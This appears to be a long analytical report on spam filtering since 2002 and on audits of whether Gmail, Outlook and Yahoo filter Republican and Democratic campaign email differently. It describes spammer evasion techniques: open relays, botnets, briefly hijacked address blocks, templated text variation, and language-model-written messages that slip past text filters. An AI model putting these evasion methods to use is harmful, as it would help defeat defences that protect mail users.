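The researchers also worked out which messages each release would have caught at the usual threshold of 5.0 points. They sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The table gives the percentage of each group that each release caught, and the bottom row gives the average across groups, weighted by size.

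| Kind of spam | Share of total | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known kinds | 41 | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Common from about 2004 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Growing from 2007 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| All spam | 100 | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

The totals overstate how well the later releases worked, because their developers had already seen most of this spam. But the totals show fairly well what happened to anyone who did not update. The second group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, and the 2002 release caught only 7% of it.

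Updating a filter could also make it miss spam that earlier versions had caught. The developers regularly deleted rules they no longer thought useful, including 253 of the 636 rules in the 2007 release. The 2007 release caught a third of the oldest group of spam, while the 2009 release caught none. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release recognised best was rising again. Guerra and colleagues suspected that some spammers had gone back to a trick that the newer filter no longer detected well, and suggested running old and new filters together. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game went through a similar cycle.

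They also noticed that the developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. A spammer with an unusual method and a small operation might therefore have escaped attention for years.

### Which tricks survived

Some tricks almost disappeared once SpamAssassin could detect them. One kind of invalid Outlook message number appeared in 23% of spam before the filter had a rule for it and in 1% afterwards. Subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Other signs of spam became more common even though the filter had rules for them. For example, illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%.

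Guerra and colleagues list ten signs that persisted in this way. Five concern the name the sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. By then spammers were sending much of their mail from other people's computers, and they may have found these details harder to change than the text. It's also possible that the signs became more common simply because spammers were using such computers more.

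In a 2006 study of spam from the SpamArchive project, Pu and Webb tried to count the tricks that had died out. They looked at 495 SpamAssassin tests, each of which detects one technique. They classed 236 of the techniques as extinct, 64 as coexisting with the filters, and 195 as "complex" because they varied too much or combined several patterns. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise with 169,274 messages from South African mail servers and counted 316 extinct, 197 coexisting and 111 complex.

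Both studies therefore put the extinct techniques at about half of the total, but their results are less comparable than this agreement suggests. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Their definition of an extinct technique also includes techniques that never appeared in the collection. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the older version were still in the newer one. The share of coexisting techniques rose from 13% to 31% between the studies, which shows how much the results depended on such choices.

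### Blocking the sender

Mail administrators also tried refusing all mail from known spammers, whatever it said. From 1997, a mail server could check the internet address of the computer contacting it against a constantly updated blocklist and reject the message if the address was listed. Spammers got round this by sending through open relays, which are mail servers that will forward anything for anyone. In 2002, a large number of unprotected machines came online in Asia, mainly in South Korea and China, and spam surged around the world. According to Fawcett, some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries, including legitimate messages.

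Spammers then turned to botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals have taken over and control remotely. Josephsen cites an estimate by the security company IronPort that botnets sent 80% of all spam in 2006. A few spammers falsely announced to the internet's routers that a block of unused addresses was theirs, sent spam from it for up to 15 minutes, and vanished. Blocklists couldn't include these addresses in advance because nobody had seen them before. Josephsen concluded that any defence based on internet addresses would fail, and recommended concentrating on the text of messages instead.

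Earlier research had given more reason to expect that blocking ranges of IP addresses would work, because it found that most spam came from a few ranges. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined about two million spam messages from January 2006 to May 2009 and found that the bots were spreading widely across IP addresses. This made it harder to block them by range without also blocking legitimate senders.

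Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, observed a blocklist's effect from inside the Storm botnet. They infected machines of their own with Storm's software, and eight of these relayed instructions to the bots sending the spam and returned reports of which messages had been delivered. The researchers compared these reports with a blocklist of four to six million addresses. Once a bot was on the list, most of the mail domains it targeted accepted a smaller share of its messages, though some of this drop may have occurred because filters had learned to recognise the text. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence at all. Blocklists were not the dead end that Josephsen had described, but they worked only for the mail services that used them.

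### What a spam message earned

Kanich and colleagues also used their position inside Storm to find out how many people bought anything. They changed the links in some of the spam the botnet was already sending, so that anyone who clicked on a pharmacy advertisement reached a harmless copy of the shop that did not collect payment details. The experiment lasted 26 days and covered 347.6 million pharmacy messages.

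| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 orders would have brought in 2,731.88 dollars, or an average of 97.57 dollars each. For the shop and the spammer together, this works out at

$$\frac{28 \times 97.57 \text{ dollars}}{347.6 \text{ million messages}} \approx 7.86 \text{ dollars per million messages}$$

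A spammer who advertised for somebody else's shop typically kept about half the revenue, or just under 4 dollars per million messages. Hiring a botnet to send them cost almost 80 dollars per million, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves and paying only to maintain their software. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest did equally well all year, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about 3.5 million dollars. They called this assumption dangerous because they had seen so few sales, and warned other researchers not to apply their rates to other campaigns.

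These figures help explain why raising the sender's costs could work where filtering by text could not. Changing the text costs a spammer almost nothing. Storm's software assembled each message from a template with interchangeable parts, so no two were alike. If a filter caught more messages, the spammer could make up the loss by sending more. But an extra cost of $4 per million messages would have used up a typical spammer's entire share of this campaign's income. A company that advertised by post paid at least $250 per thousand letters, which would not be worthwhile for such a tiny response.

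The experiment also shows how well some filters were already working. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. These results come from a single botnet over a few weeks, and the researchers warned against using them to rank the services. Still, Storm's pharmacy campaign apparently remained profitable, presumably because many other people had weaker filters.

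### The banks behind the shops

A spammer who advertises goods also needs a website, a domain name and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and worked out which network of shops was behind each site selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to see where the money went. The payment details they obtained for 76 of the orders led to 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

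Websites were easy to replace because there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A domain name could cost less than a dollar. A new bank account for card payments took far more effort, because the shop had to satisfy the bank, the card network and a payment processor, which took several days or more. Few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. If a bank closed the account, the shop would lose its sales until it found another bank.

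The 95% figure measures the volume of spam, not the value of sales. It also rests on the assumption that each network of shops nearly always used the same bank, which was true of almost all the test orders. Levchenko and colleagues showed where this business was weak, but they did not test what would happen if the banks closed the accounts. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing them would end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. Some spam doesn't need such a bank. Two of the three Storm campaigns that Kanich and colleagues measured were meant to infect computers and add them to the botnet.

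### Authentication and reputation

Sender reputation also raises a spammer's costs, but only if the mail service knows who sent the message. Email was designed without any check on the "From" address, and spammers exploited this. Most of the messages that Wang and colleagues studied had forged sender details, often with addresses at Yahoo or Hotmail.

Mail services now use three main checks:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
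- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check against a key published by the domain.
- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner tells other mail services what to do with messages that fail these checks, or that pass them for a different domain from the one in the "From" address.

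None of these checks can show whether a message is spam, because a spammer can buy a domain and set up all three correctly. Josephsen wrote in 2006 that SPF had already been defeated, and complained that it broke mail forwarding. The checks do make it harder for a spammer to exploit someone else's good reputation. A spammer can buy a new domain for a dollar, but it has no reputation, and building a good one takes time and requires sending mail that people want.

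In 2024 Gmail and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Since February of that year, Google has required everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. Google also tells senders to keep their complaint rate, the share of messages delivered to inboxes that recipients report as spam, below 0.3%, and recommends staying below 0.1%. For a sender with 5,000 messages delivered to inboxes each day, that means fewer than 15 complaints a day, and preferably fewer than five.

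These rules apply whatever the message says, so better wording doesn't help a sender meet them. Google also advises senders to start with a small number of messages and increase it slowly. Doing so would ruin a spammer who needs to send hundreds of millions of messages before the filters catch up. It is less of a problem for an established shop, though a new one also has to build up slowly.

Reputation systems can hurt honest senders in other ways. Several small organisations may send mail from one internet address, and if one of them sends spam, the others' messages may go to the spam folder too. Filters also can't detect the good intention behind a fake phishing email sent as a training exercise, and Google warns companies not to send such emails because they could damage the company's domain reputation.

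Google has since given senders more detail about how it judges them. In August 2026, Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* showed whether a domain met each requirement and rated its reputation as bad, low, medium or high. Gmail almost always rejects mail from senders rated bad or marks it as spam. Bulk senders also had to act on unsubscribe requests within 48 hours.

A fall in the published complaint rate doesn't prove that senders are behaving better, because the rate counts only messages that reach the inbox. Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages, all of them reach the inbox, and 500 people report them as spam. The complaint rate is 0.5%. If Gmail then starts sending 90,000 of the company's messages to the spam folder, and 10 of the remaining 10,000 recipients complain, the rate falls to 0.1%, although the company hasn't changed anything. Google warns that a sudden drop to zero may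 mean that its filter is catching most of the sender's mail.

### Spam written by AI

Spammers were already varying their messages automatically in 2008, as Storm's templates show. A language model can vary them much better by writing each recipient a fluent message on a subject likely to interest them. These messages lack some of the clues that text filters used to rely on, such as odd spellings and strings of unrelated words. They are less effective against a filter that relies on sender reputation.

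Better writing could also make spam more profitable. At the rates that Kanich and colleagues measured, a spammer who hired a botnet would have lost money unless the price of hiring it fell to a twentieth of what it was. If personal messages persuaded 20 times as many people to buy, the spammer would break even at the old price, even if filters worked as well as before.

A fraudster might also send a few hundred convincing messages a day from a genuine account, which would pass the basic checks and send too few messages for Google's bulk-sender rules to apply. Mail services would then have to rely on the text again, or on unusual behaviour by the account. The spam archives that Guerra and Wang studied end in 2010 and 2013, before language models could write this well, so they can't show whether filters caught such messages.

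### Did the filters win or lose?

Observers disagreed about whether filters were beating spammers. Josephsen thought in 2006 that learning filters had nearly won. The introduction to a published extract from Brunton's history *Spam* describes scientists fighting "a constantly losing battle". The security company Kaspersky reported that spam's share of email had fallen throughout 2012 to its lowest level in five years, and an article on its findings called spam a dying business. Wang and colleagues disagreed, arguing that spammers had become more sophisticated. They cited the number of computers the average spam message passed through on its way to the recipient, which rose from about two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013.

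None of this shows how much spam reached people's inboxes. Spam's share of email can fall because spammers have moved to social networks, and a more complicated route doesn't mean more messages arrive. Spammers can also forge part of the record of a message's route, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

A more basic limitation is that the spamtrap archives contain no legitimate mail. The test by Guerra and colleagues therefore shows that updated rules caught more spam, but not whether they also blocked more legitimate messages. The traps also miss spammers who avoid them, for example by writing only to people whose names and jobs they know.

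The mail services have much better data but publish little of it, and even they can't count fraud that nobody notices or reports. Kanich and colleagues avoided this problem for a few weeks in 2008. They knew which messages in their test accounts came from Storm, so they could count the ones that reached the inbox. Showing whether filters were getting better or worse would require repeating such a test every year, with current spam and a fair sample of legitimate mail.

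## Audits of how mail services treat partisan email

American candidates raise much of their money by email, so a party whose messages go to spam may lose donations. Academics, journalists, campaign consultants and anti-spam companies have tried to find out whether mail services treat Republicans and Democrats differently. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because they measured different things. Some counted how much of each party's mail went to spam, which can reveal an outcome disparity. A few compared similar emails to try to test for unequal treatment. Other evidence covers only the senders' behaviour, such as how often each side emails people who never signed up.

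### The North Carolina State study

By far the largest count comes from Iqbal and colleagues, four computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They opened 102 new accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed all of them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates, 126 Democrats and 110 Republicans. The candidates were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 people running for the Senate and 156 for the House. The accounts received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

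The researchers left 66 of the accounts untouched to see how each service treated a new subscriber's mail by default. Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam. Yahoo also filtered more Democratic than Republican email, by 14.2 percentage points. The rates varied little among the 22 accounts at each service, and the account holder's invented age, sex and ethnicity made no difference. An earlier audit by The Markup (2020) used a single Gmail account, which received 5,134 emails from 171 senders. The journalists warned that other people's results might differ, and they did not determine why Gmail sorted the messages as it did.

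The paper says Gmail marked "59.3% more" Republican than Democratic emails as spam, and others have repeated the phrase. The figure is the difference in percentage points between the two parties' spam rates. A Republican rate 59% higher than the Democratic rate would be about 13%, but the actual Republican rate was more than eight times the Democratic one.

Press coverage has distorted the study in other ways. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported the results for all three services but named only Gmail in the headline. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, called the study a "debunked" one by political consultants, but university computer scientists wrote it, and the paper names no funder. The Krebs article identifies no error in the study's counts. It notes that other services filtered more Democratic mail, which the study itself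 had reported.

Gmail filtered a growing share of Republican mail as the election approached, while the share of Democratic mail it filtered stayed below 15%. Volume may explain part of this, since Gmail tended to filter a larger share of a party's mail in weeks when that party sent more (the correlation was about 0.45 for each party). Yahoo showed a similar pattern for Democrats, but filtered a smaller share of Republican mail when Republicans sent more.

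### What changed when users moved their mail

In the other 36 accounts, the researchers acted like users with strong preferences. At each service, they read every message in four accounts, regularly moved everything from the inbox to spam in another four, and regularly moved everything from spam to the inbox in the last four. The table shows the percentage of mail that Gmail sent to spam. For the accounts where the researchers moved mail, it shows the percentage after five rounds of moves, five days apart.

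| What the user did | Republican mail | Democratic mail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6 | 8.2 |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 5.34 | 0 |

Gmail would deliver almost all campaign emails to the inbox of a user who kept moving them out of the spam folder. Outlook barely responded to the same behavior, with its spam rates falling by 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and 8.3 for Republican ones. Yahoo's rates also fell only slightly.

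*GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, published by WinRed, the main Republican donation platform, reports that Republican staff repeatedly moved their own candidates' emails to the inbox, but Gmail kept filtering them. The experiment found the opposite, although it took place in 2020 and used only four Gmail accounts for this test. Even if moving messages to the inbox works, it does little for a campaign whose supporters never open their spam folders.

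Reading every message, in contrast, hardly affected any of the three services. Spam Resource's *FTC* (2025), by a specialist in email delivery, makes the common argument that Gmail puts mail in the inbox when subscribers show interest in it. The small effect of reading is only weak evidence against this, because Gmail may measure interest across millions of recipients, in which case four accounts that opened everything would make little difference.

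### Comparing similar emails

The simplest innocent explanation for Gmail's gap is that Republicans wrote emails that looked more like spam. The ideal experiment to test this would have had both parties send the same emails. Iqbal and colleagues couldn't arrange that, so they used propensity score matching, a way of finding similar items in two groups.

For each email $i$, they calculated a propensity score

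$$e_i = \Pr(Z_i = 1 \mid X_{i1}, \ldots, X_{iK})$$

where $Z_i = 1$ means that the email came from the party that the service filtered more, and $X_{i1}$ to $X_{iK}$ are measured features of the email. For Gmail, the score is the probability that an email is Republican, judging only by those features. The researchers then paired each Republican email with the Democratic email whose score was closest. They discarded it if no score was close enough, and tightened the limit until the two matched groups had nearly the same average score. Any remaining difference in how often Gmail filtered the two groups could not be due to the features they had matched.

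One round of matching used ten features of an email's form, including its length, its number of links, images and capitalised words, and whether the subject line began with "Re:" or "Fwd:". Six more rounds used vocabulary. For these, the researchers took a list of 65 topics from *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur and colleagues' analysis of more than 105,000 campaign emails from the 2020 election cycle.

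The gap remained in every round of matching. At Gmail it stayed close to 59 points in most rounds and above 40 in all. It shrank most when the researchers matched emails on words about campaign events or political issues. Gmail had filtered almost all the Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina or the "radical left", and most of these dropped out of the comparison because few Democratic emails resembled them.

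From this, the researchers concluded that the sender's party appeared to influence the filters' decisions. The matching doesn't establish that, because it left out the sender. All they knew about each sender was the internet address of the server that sent the message, and they decided not to use it because they thought a filter was very unlikely to penalise the servers of the large companies that sent most of the mail. Four companies had sent over 80% of the Republican mail, and four had sent over 80% of the Democratic mail. But only two, Amazon and Mailgun, were on both lists. Republicans also used BlueHornet and Acoustic, while Democrats also used Blue State Digital and NGP VAN, a technology company that works for Democratic campaigns.

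The larger omission is the reputation of each campaign's domain. Suppose two candidates send the same appeal, one to people who signed up last month and the other to a list bought from a broker. The texts would match, but the second candidate would receive more complaints, and a filter would have good reason to treat the two differently. To account for this, the researchers would have needed each domain's complaint rate, which only the mail services had. Matching on the domain itself wouldn't have worked, because every candidate's domain belongs to one party and has no counterpart in the other.

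The study is therefore strong evidence that filtering outcomes differed by party, but much weaker evidence that the services treated the parties unequally. It also doesn't show that poor Republican mailing lists caused the difference. The accounts at all three services subscribed to the same candidates in the same months, yet Outlook and Yahoo filtered Democrats' email more. If Republicans had been worse senders, all three services should have filtered Republicans' email more. The services may weigh the same evidence differently, or their users may complain about different candidates.

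Some of those complaints may also be dishonest. A commenter on the Krebs on Security article promised to mark every Republican email as spam from then on. If enough people did this, they would poison the filter, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Later counts

*US Email Politics* (2024) repeated the audit on a smaller scale in March 2024 for EmailTooltester, Brandl's website about email marketing software. Phillips and Brandl subscribed 28 accounts at seven mail services to 185 candidates, 118 of them Republicans and 58 Democrats, and collected 4,161 emails in about a month. The table gives the percentage that went to spam.

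| Service | Republican mail | Democratic mail |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 32.5 | 10.3 |
| Gmail | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| GMX | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Outlook | 24.1 | 39.6 |
| Proton | 7.8 | 36.7 |
| Yahoo | 22.3 | 6.3 |
| Zoho | 13.1 | 0.4 |

Gmail and Outlook each leaned toward the same party as in 2020, but Yahoo now filtered Republican emails more than Democratic ones. Some of these percentages depend on very few messages, since the accounts at each service received only about 130 Republican emails on average.

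The overall result depends heavily on one campaign. Phillips and Brandl report that 16.2% of Republican emails and 12.5% of Democratic ones went to spam. Their own counts, 128 out of 917 and 340 out of 3,056, work out at 14.0% and 11.1%. Biden's campaign sent 1,405 of the Democratic emails, and only 73 of those went to spam. Without the emails from Biden and Trump, the rates are

$$\frac{340-73}{3056-1405} = 16.2\% \text{ for Democrats}, \qquad \frac{128-12}{917-30} = 13.1\% \text{ for Republicans}$$

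so the gap reverses. Twelve of Trump's 30 emails went to spam. At least one of them, a welcome message, had failed the DMARC check, so the campaign was partly at fault.

Gmail marked a far smaller share of Republican candidates' emails as spam in 2024 than in 2020, but the figures aren't comparable. The 2024 count ran in March, eight months before the election, and Gmail's rate had risen during the 2020 campaign. The candidates were also different, and those in 2024 sent far fewer emails to each account.

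Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* describes a March 2026 report from Inbox.GOP, a project that tracks whether Republican emails reach the inbox. The report covered more than 12,000 emails to Gmail over 90 days. Gmail delivered 64% of the Democratic emails to the inbox and 46% of the Republican ones. In the final week, the figures were 70% and just over 40%. Inbox.GOP has an obvious interest in the result. Townhall, a conservative news site, doesn't say who paid for the report, how many accounts it used or which campaigns it covered.

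The test accounts opened and clicked on both parties' emails equally. Townhall thought this seemed to refute Google's statement that its filters apply signals such as spam reports equally to every sender. But equal behaviour in the test accounts rules out only one possible cause of the gap, because real recipients may still have reported one party's emails more often. The report therefore adds evidence that outcomes differed between the parties, at least for the campaigns it covered, but doesn't show that the filters treated them unequally.

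### Changing only the donation link

Townhall reports that Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, tested Gmail's filtering in the summer of 2025 by sending emails that differed only in their link. Some linked to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and others to ActBlue, its Democratic equivalent. The WinRed version went to spam with a warning, and the ActBlue version went to the inbox. The firm said its own network was not the cause, because other consultancies' campaigns had the same problem.

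According to PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025), Targeted Victory complained to Google on 30 June, and Google acknowledged on 22 July that it was flagging WinRed links. The firm ran the test itself and was not a neutral party, since its clients include the National Republican Senatorial Committee. Neither article gives the number of emails or accounts. Still, anyone with a few Gmail accounts could have repeated the test, so a false claim would have been risky.

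This test is better evidence of cause than matching. The two versions differed only in the link, so the link must have caused the difference in treatment. Other features of the email, such as too many capital letters or a poor subject line, cannot explain it.

But the test doesn't show why Gmail's filter counted the link against the email. WinRed and ActBlue are separate domains, and thousands of other emails contribute to each one's record. If WinRed's record was worse, the two emails differed in a way that a filter may reasonably take into account. If the records were equally good, the test would be strong evidence of unequal treatment.

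### Emails to people who never signed up

Spamtraps give some idea of those records. Krebs on Security reported figures from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors large numbers of these addresses. In the last week of July 2025, its traps received nearly four times as many emails from WinRed as from ActBlue. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, said its traps showed the same pattern. Neither company's data came from a test commissioned by a campaign.

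A spamtrap collects mail regardless of its content. Spam Resource points out that the sender's politics make no difference either. The counts are therefore evidence about the senders' conduct, but they don't directly show whether Gmail treated two equally good senders differently.

The counts also give only the number of trap hits, not the total number of emails each side sent, so they don't support a figure as precise as "four times as spammy." If campaigns using WinRed sent four times as many emails that week to equally clean lists, they would also hit four times as many traps. Email volume can differ a lot between the parties. In the 2024 count by Phillips and Brandl, the average Democratic candidate sent almost seven times as many emails as the average Republican.

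A campaign can hit a spam trap without having bought its list. Many of the Koli-Lõks traps use domains that once belonged to other people, probably often in the United States. Someone with an address at one of those domains might have signed up for a campaign's emails years ago. If the domain later expired and became a trap, the campaign's mistake was continuing to email a dead address. Hits on many of SURBL's traps are harder to excuse, because those domains are publicly listed only in registration records. Dijkxhoorn thought that the senders had either collected these addresses themselves or, more likely, bought lists containing them.

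Dijkxhoorn also said that WinRed had asked why SURBL had marked some of its domains or other assets as a risk. He offered likely causes, and WinRed replied only that SURBL was interfering in American elections. WinRed did not respond to Krebs's request for comment.

### How both findings can be right

Targeted Victory showed that a WinRed link could send an otherwise acceptable email to spam. The trap counts suggest why the link might have had a bad reputation. When many campaigns use one donation platform, their emails link to the same domain, so a filter that keeps a record for each link will group careful campaigns with careless ones.

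Suppose the text of an appeal gives it a 20% chance of being spam, which is odds of 1 to 4. In earlier mail, links to one donation platform were 20 times as common in spam as in good mail, and links to the other were 5 times as common. If the filter treats the link as separate evidence, the odds become

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 20 = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{4} \times 5 = 1.25$$

The first version has an 83% chance of being spam and the second 56%. With a threshold of 80%, the filter blocks the first and delivers the second, although it has no information about either party. These numbers are invented, and Gmail's real calculation is certainly more complicated, but this filter would produce the result Targeted Victory saw.

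A careful Republican campaign would still have a fair complaint in this situation, because other campaigns' bad lists would be keeping its email out of the inbox. The same email would have reached the inbox with a different link. Whether this counts as unequal treatment depends on whether one compares links or campaigns. Gmail would be applying the same rule to both links, but it would be treating two careful campaigns differently because of the other campaigns that use each link.

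In March 2026 Inbox.GOP found that Gmail was still attaching warnings to some Republican emails with WinRed links. In one case, Gmail warned that the linked site had hosted phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal personal information. In a post reproduced by Townhall, Inbox.GOP called for "white-label" links, which would show the campaign's own domain instead of WinRed's. These links would let a filter judge each campaign separately, but they would also let a careless campaign escape WinRed's bad record.

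WinRed disputes the innocent explanation. Its article claims that Google relies on the blocklists Spamhaus and SURBL, and that these had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If a blocklist listed a domain because of its politics and Google followed the list, Google would be treating senders unequally, even if nobody there knew why the domain was listed. Dijkxhoorn told Krebs that SURBL ignores content and acts on what reaches its spam traps. The records behind each listing could settle this by showing whether WinRed's domains had hit more traps than domains SURBL didn't list.

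Another, cheaper test would be to register two new domains, forward one to WinRed and the other to ActBlue, and send two emails that are identical except for which domain they link to. If Gmail still sent only the WinRed version to spam, the reputation of WinRed's own domain would be a less convincing explanation. It wouldn't be ruled out, because Gmail might follow the link and recognise where it led.

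### The parties' mail systems

The North Carolina State study left out the servers, which seem to differ greatly between the parties. Email Chaos Theory's *You Mapped the Maze. We Built the Exit* (2026) summarises a survey of 75 federal campaigns by the Center for Campaign Innovation. Of the 35 Democratic campaigns, 34 sent their mail through NGP VAN, and 63% of them shared a single block of internet addresses. The 40 Republican campaigns used at least 12 platforms and 25 address blocks. One Republican House campaign shared its block with a ski resort, a medical supplier and a bank in Peru.

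A new Democratic candidate may therefore start on servers with more than a decade of history, while a new Republican is more likely to share servers with strangers. This could put Republicans at a real disadvantage even if both candidates had equally good lists and the filter was politically neutral. Republicans could reduce that disadvantage by sharing a well-run system of their own.

The article comes from Campaign Nucleus, which sells such a system to conservative campaigns and so has a reason to present the problem as one of infrastructure. The company agrees with the survey that the Republican campaigns passed the usual authentication and blocklist checks. But it argues that Gmail now relies more on the sending domain than on the server's address, which would make the Democrats' shared servers less of an advantage. The survey describes campaigns in 2026, and the parties' systems may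 have differed less in 2020, when Amazon and Mailgun were among the main senders for both.

### Bad habits in both parties

Democratic fundraising practices have also drawn criticism. Easton (2022) wrote in *Will Easton* that the main Democratic committees expected any candidate who wanted their endorsement to upload a list of supporters to an exchange, which let other candidates write to people who had never heard of them. He reported that friends who had made even tiny donations were flooded with appeals, and that some had sworn never to donate online again.

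Spamtraps would probably miss much of the mail that campaigns send without permission to swapped donor lists. Trap addresses never donate, so these lists should contain very few of them, even after years of swapping. A party that swaps lists could therefore send a great deal of this mail and still have a low trap count. Complaint rates would be more likely to reveal the problem, because real people receive the messages.

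An experiment at Virginia Tech can trace this sharing directly. Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025) describes how the team created almost 300 false identities in the first year and used each for one online transaction. If an address given to only one candidate later receives mail from another, someone must have passed it on or leaked it. Augusta Free Press's *Donated to a campaign* reports that donors' addresses received about two and a half times as many emails as non-donors' addresses, regardless of the candidate's party.

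Mathur and colleagues studied the content of the emails and, according to Iqbal and colleagues, listed tactics such as false urgency, sensational claims, obscured sender names and subject lines that pretend to continue a conversation. The matching on form accounted for these subject lines by checking for "Re:" and "Fwd:", but it did not account for obscured names. If one party obscured its name more often and recipients reported those emails, the matched groups would still have differed in a way that affected the filter.

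People in both parties have criticised their own side. *They Not Like US*, a newsletter written from the Republican side, complained of fake promises to match donations, including "11000% matches", and messages about social security cheques. It argued that Gmail treated Republicans unfairly and that Republicans also abused their lists. Bonica (2026), in *Hook and Squeeze*, criticised Democratic groups that use aggressive messages to raise money, disproportionately from elderly people, and spend much of it on more fundraising. Bonica thought Republicans were the first to adopt these methods wholesale, but that the methods had since spread throughout the Democratic Party.

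### From filtered emails to lost donations

Some Republicans have tried to estimate the donations lost to filtering. In July 2026 Ellis and Powell estimated that it had cost Republicans $117 million in donations. Buzzetti put a number of lost donations in the headline of an opinion piece, *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. The two figures presumably cover different losses, because if they described the same ones, the average gift would have been about $824, far too high for the small donations that the piece discusses.

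Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how many people would have donated if the filter had delivered the emails. Suppose a campaign sends a million emails, of which 400,000 reach the inbox and bring in 40 donations. At the same rate, the 600,000 in spam would have brought in another 60. But a filter that responds to recipients' behaviour will tend to remove mail that people weren't going to read. If the emails in spam would have brought in donations at a tenth of the inbox rate, the campaign lost only six. Some of those six people may also have donated after the next email, which would reduce the loss further.

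To measure the loss properly, a mail service would have to deliver a random sample of the messages it would normally filter, and the campaigns would have to report how many of those recipients donated. Even then, the size of the loss would not show whether the filter treated the parties equally. A party could lose millions of dollars under a rule applied equally to both, or almost nothing under a filter that favoured its opponent.

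Buzzetti, who leads the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, accepts that the strongest reply to the Republican complaints is that the filtering is legitimate. He objects that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL decide which appeals reach supporters, and that campaigns have little power to challenge them. This would be a concern even if every filter were neutral. Counting emails in spam folders cannot settle it, because the dispute is over who should control the rules.

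## How the rules for political email changed, 2003 to 2026

American law leaves mail services largely free to decide how to handle campaign email. Since 2022 Republicans have tried to limit that freedom through the federal election regulator, a bill in Congress, a lawsuit and the consumer protection agency. None of these efforts forced Google to change its filter, but it changed its rules for political senders anyway, for a few months in 2022 and again in September 2026.

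### A spam law that leaves out campaigns

The main federal law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. Slawson (2024), writing in the North Carolina Law Review, calls it ineffective and points out that it overrode the stricter laws many states had passed. The act also doesn't cover political spam. Slawson thinks the drafters left it out because they were wary of a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

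The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, applies the Act almost entirely to commercial messages. According to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026), the Act generally does not cover an email that only promotes noncommercial political content. Campaigns therefore generally have no duty under the Act to honour unsubscribe requests, as shops do.

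Campaigns were thus exempt from the law long before the dispute over Gmail. From 2022, Republicans also sought an exemption from the policies of private mail services, which had become the main obstacle to getting campaign email into inboxes.

### The complaint and the bill

Iqbal and colleagues published their audit on 31 March 2022. On 26 April, three Republican committees used it in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022) relied on the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates, which covers "anything of value", including free services. The committees argued that Google had given Democrats such a service by delivering their emails while sending Republicans' emails to spam.

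The FEC doesn't treat a company's decision as a contribution if the company made it for commercial reasons. The complaint therefore had to show that business reasons could not explain why Gmail had filtered the two parties' email so differently. Google had said that its filter followed users' preferences, so the complaint's best evidence was that the difference appeared in accounts whose owners had done nothing to express a preference.

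That answer is good if the filter learns only from each account's owner, but weaker if it also applies other users' spam reports to new accounts, as a service with millions of users easily could. The complaint offered only two explanations, that Google's filter was far worse than its competitors' or that Google was helping one side. It left out the possibility that the campaigns' domains had different records. It also misstated Gmail's spam rate for Republicans as more than 820% higher than for Democrats, when it was about 720% higher.

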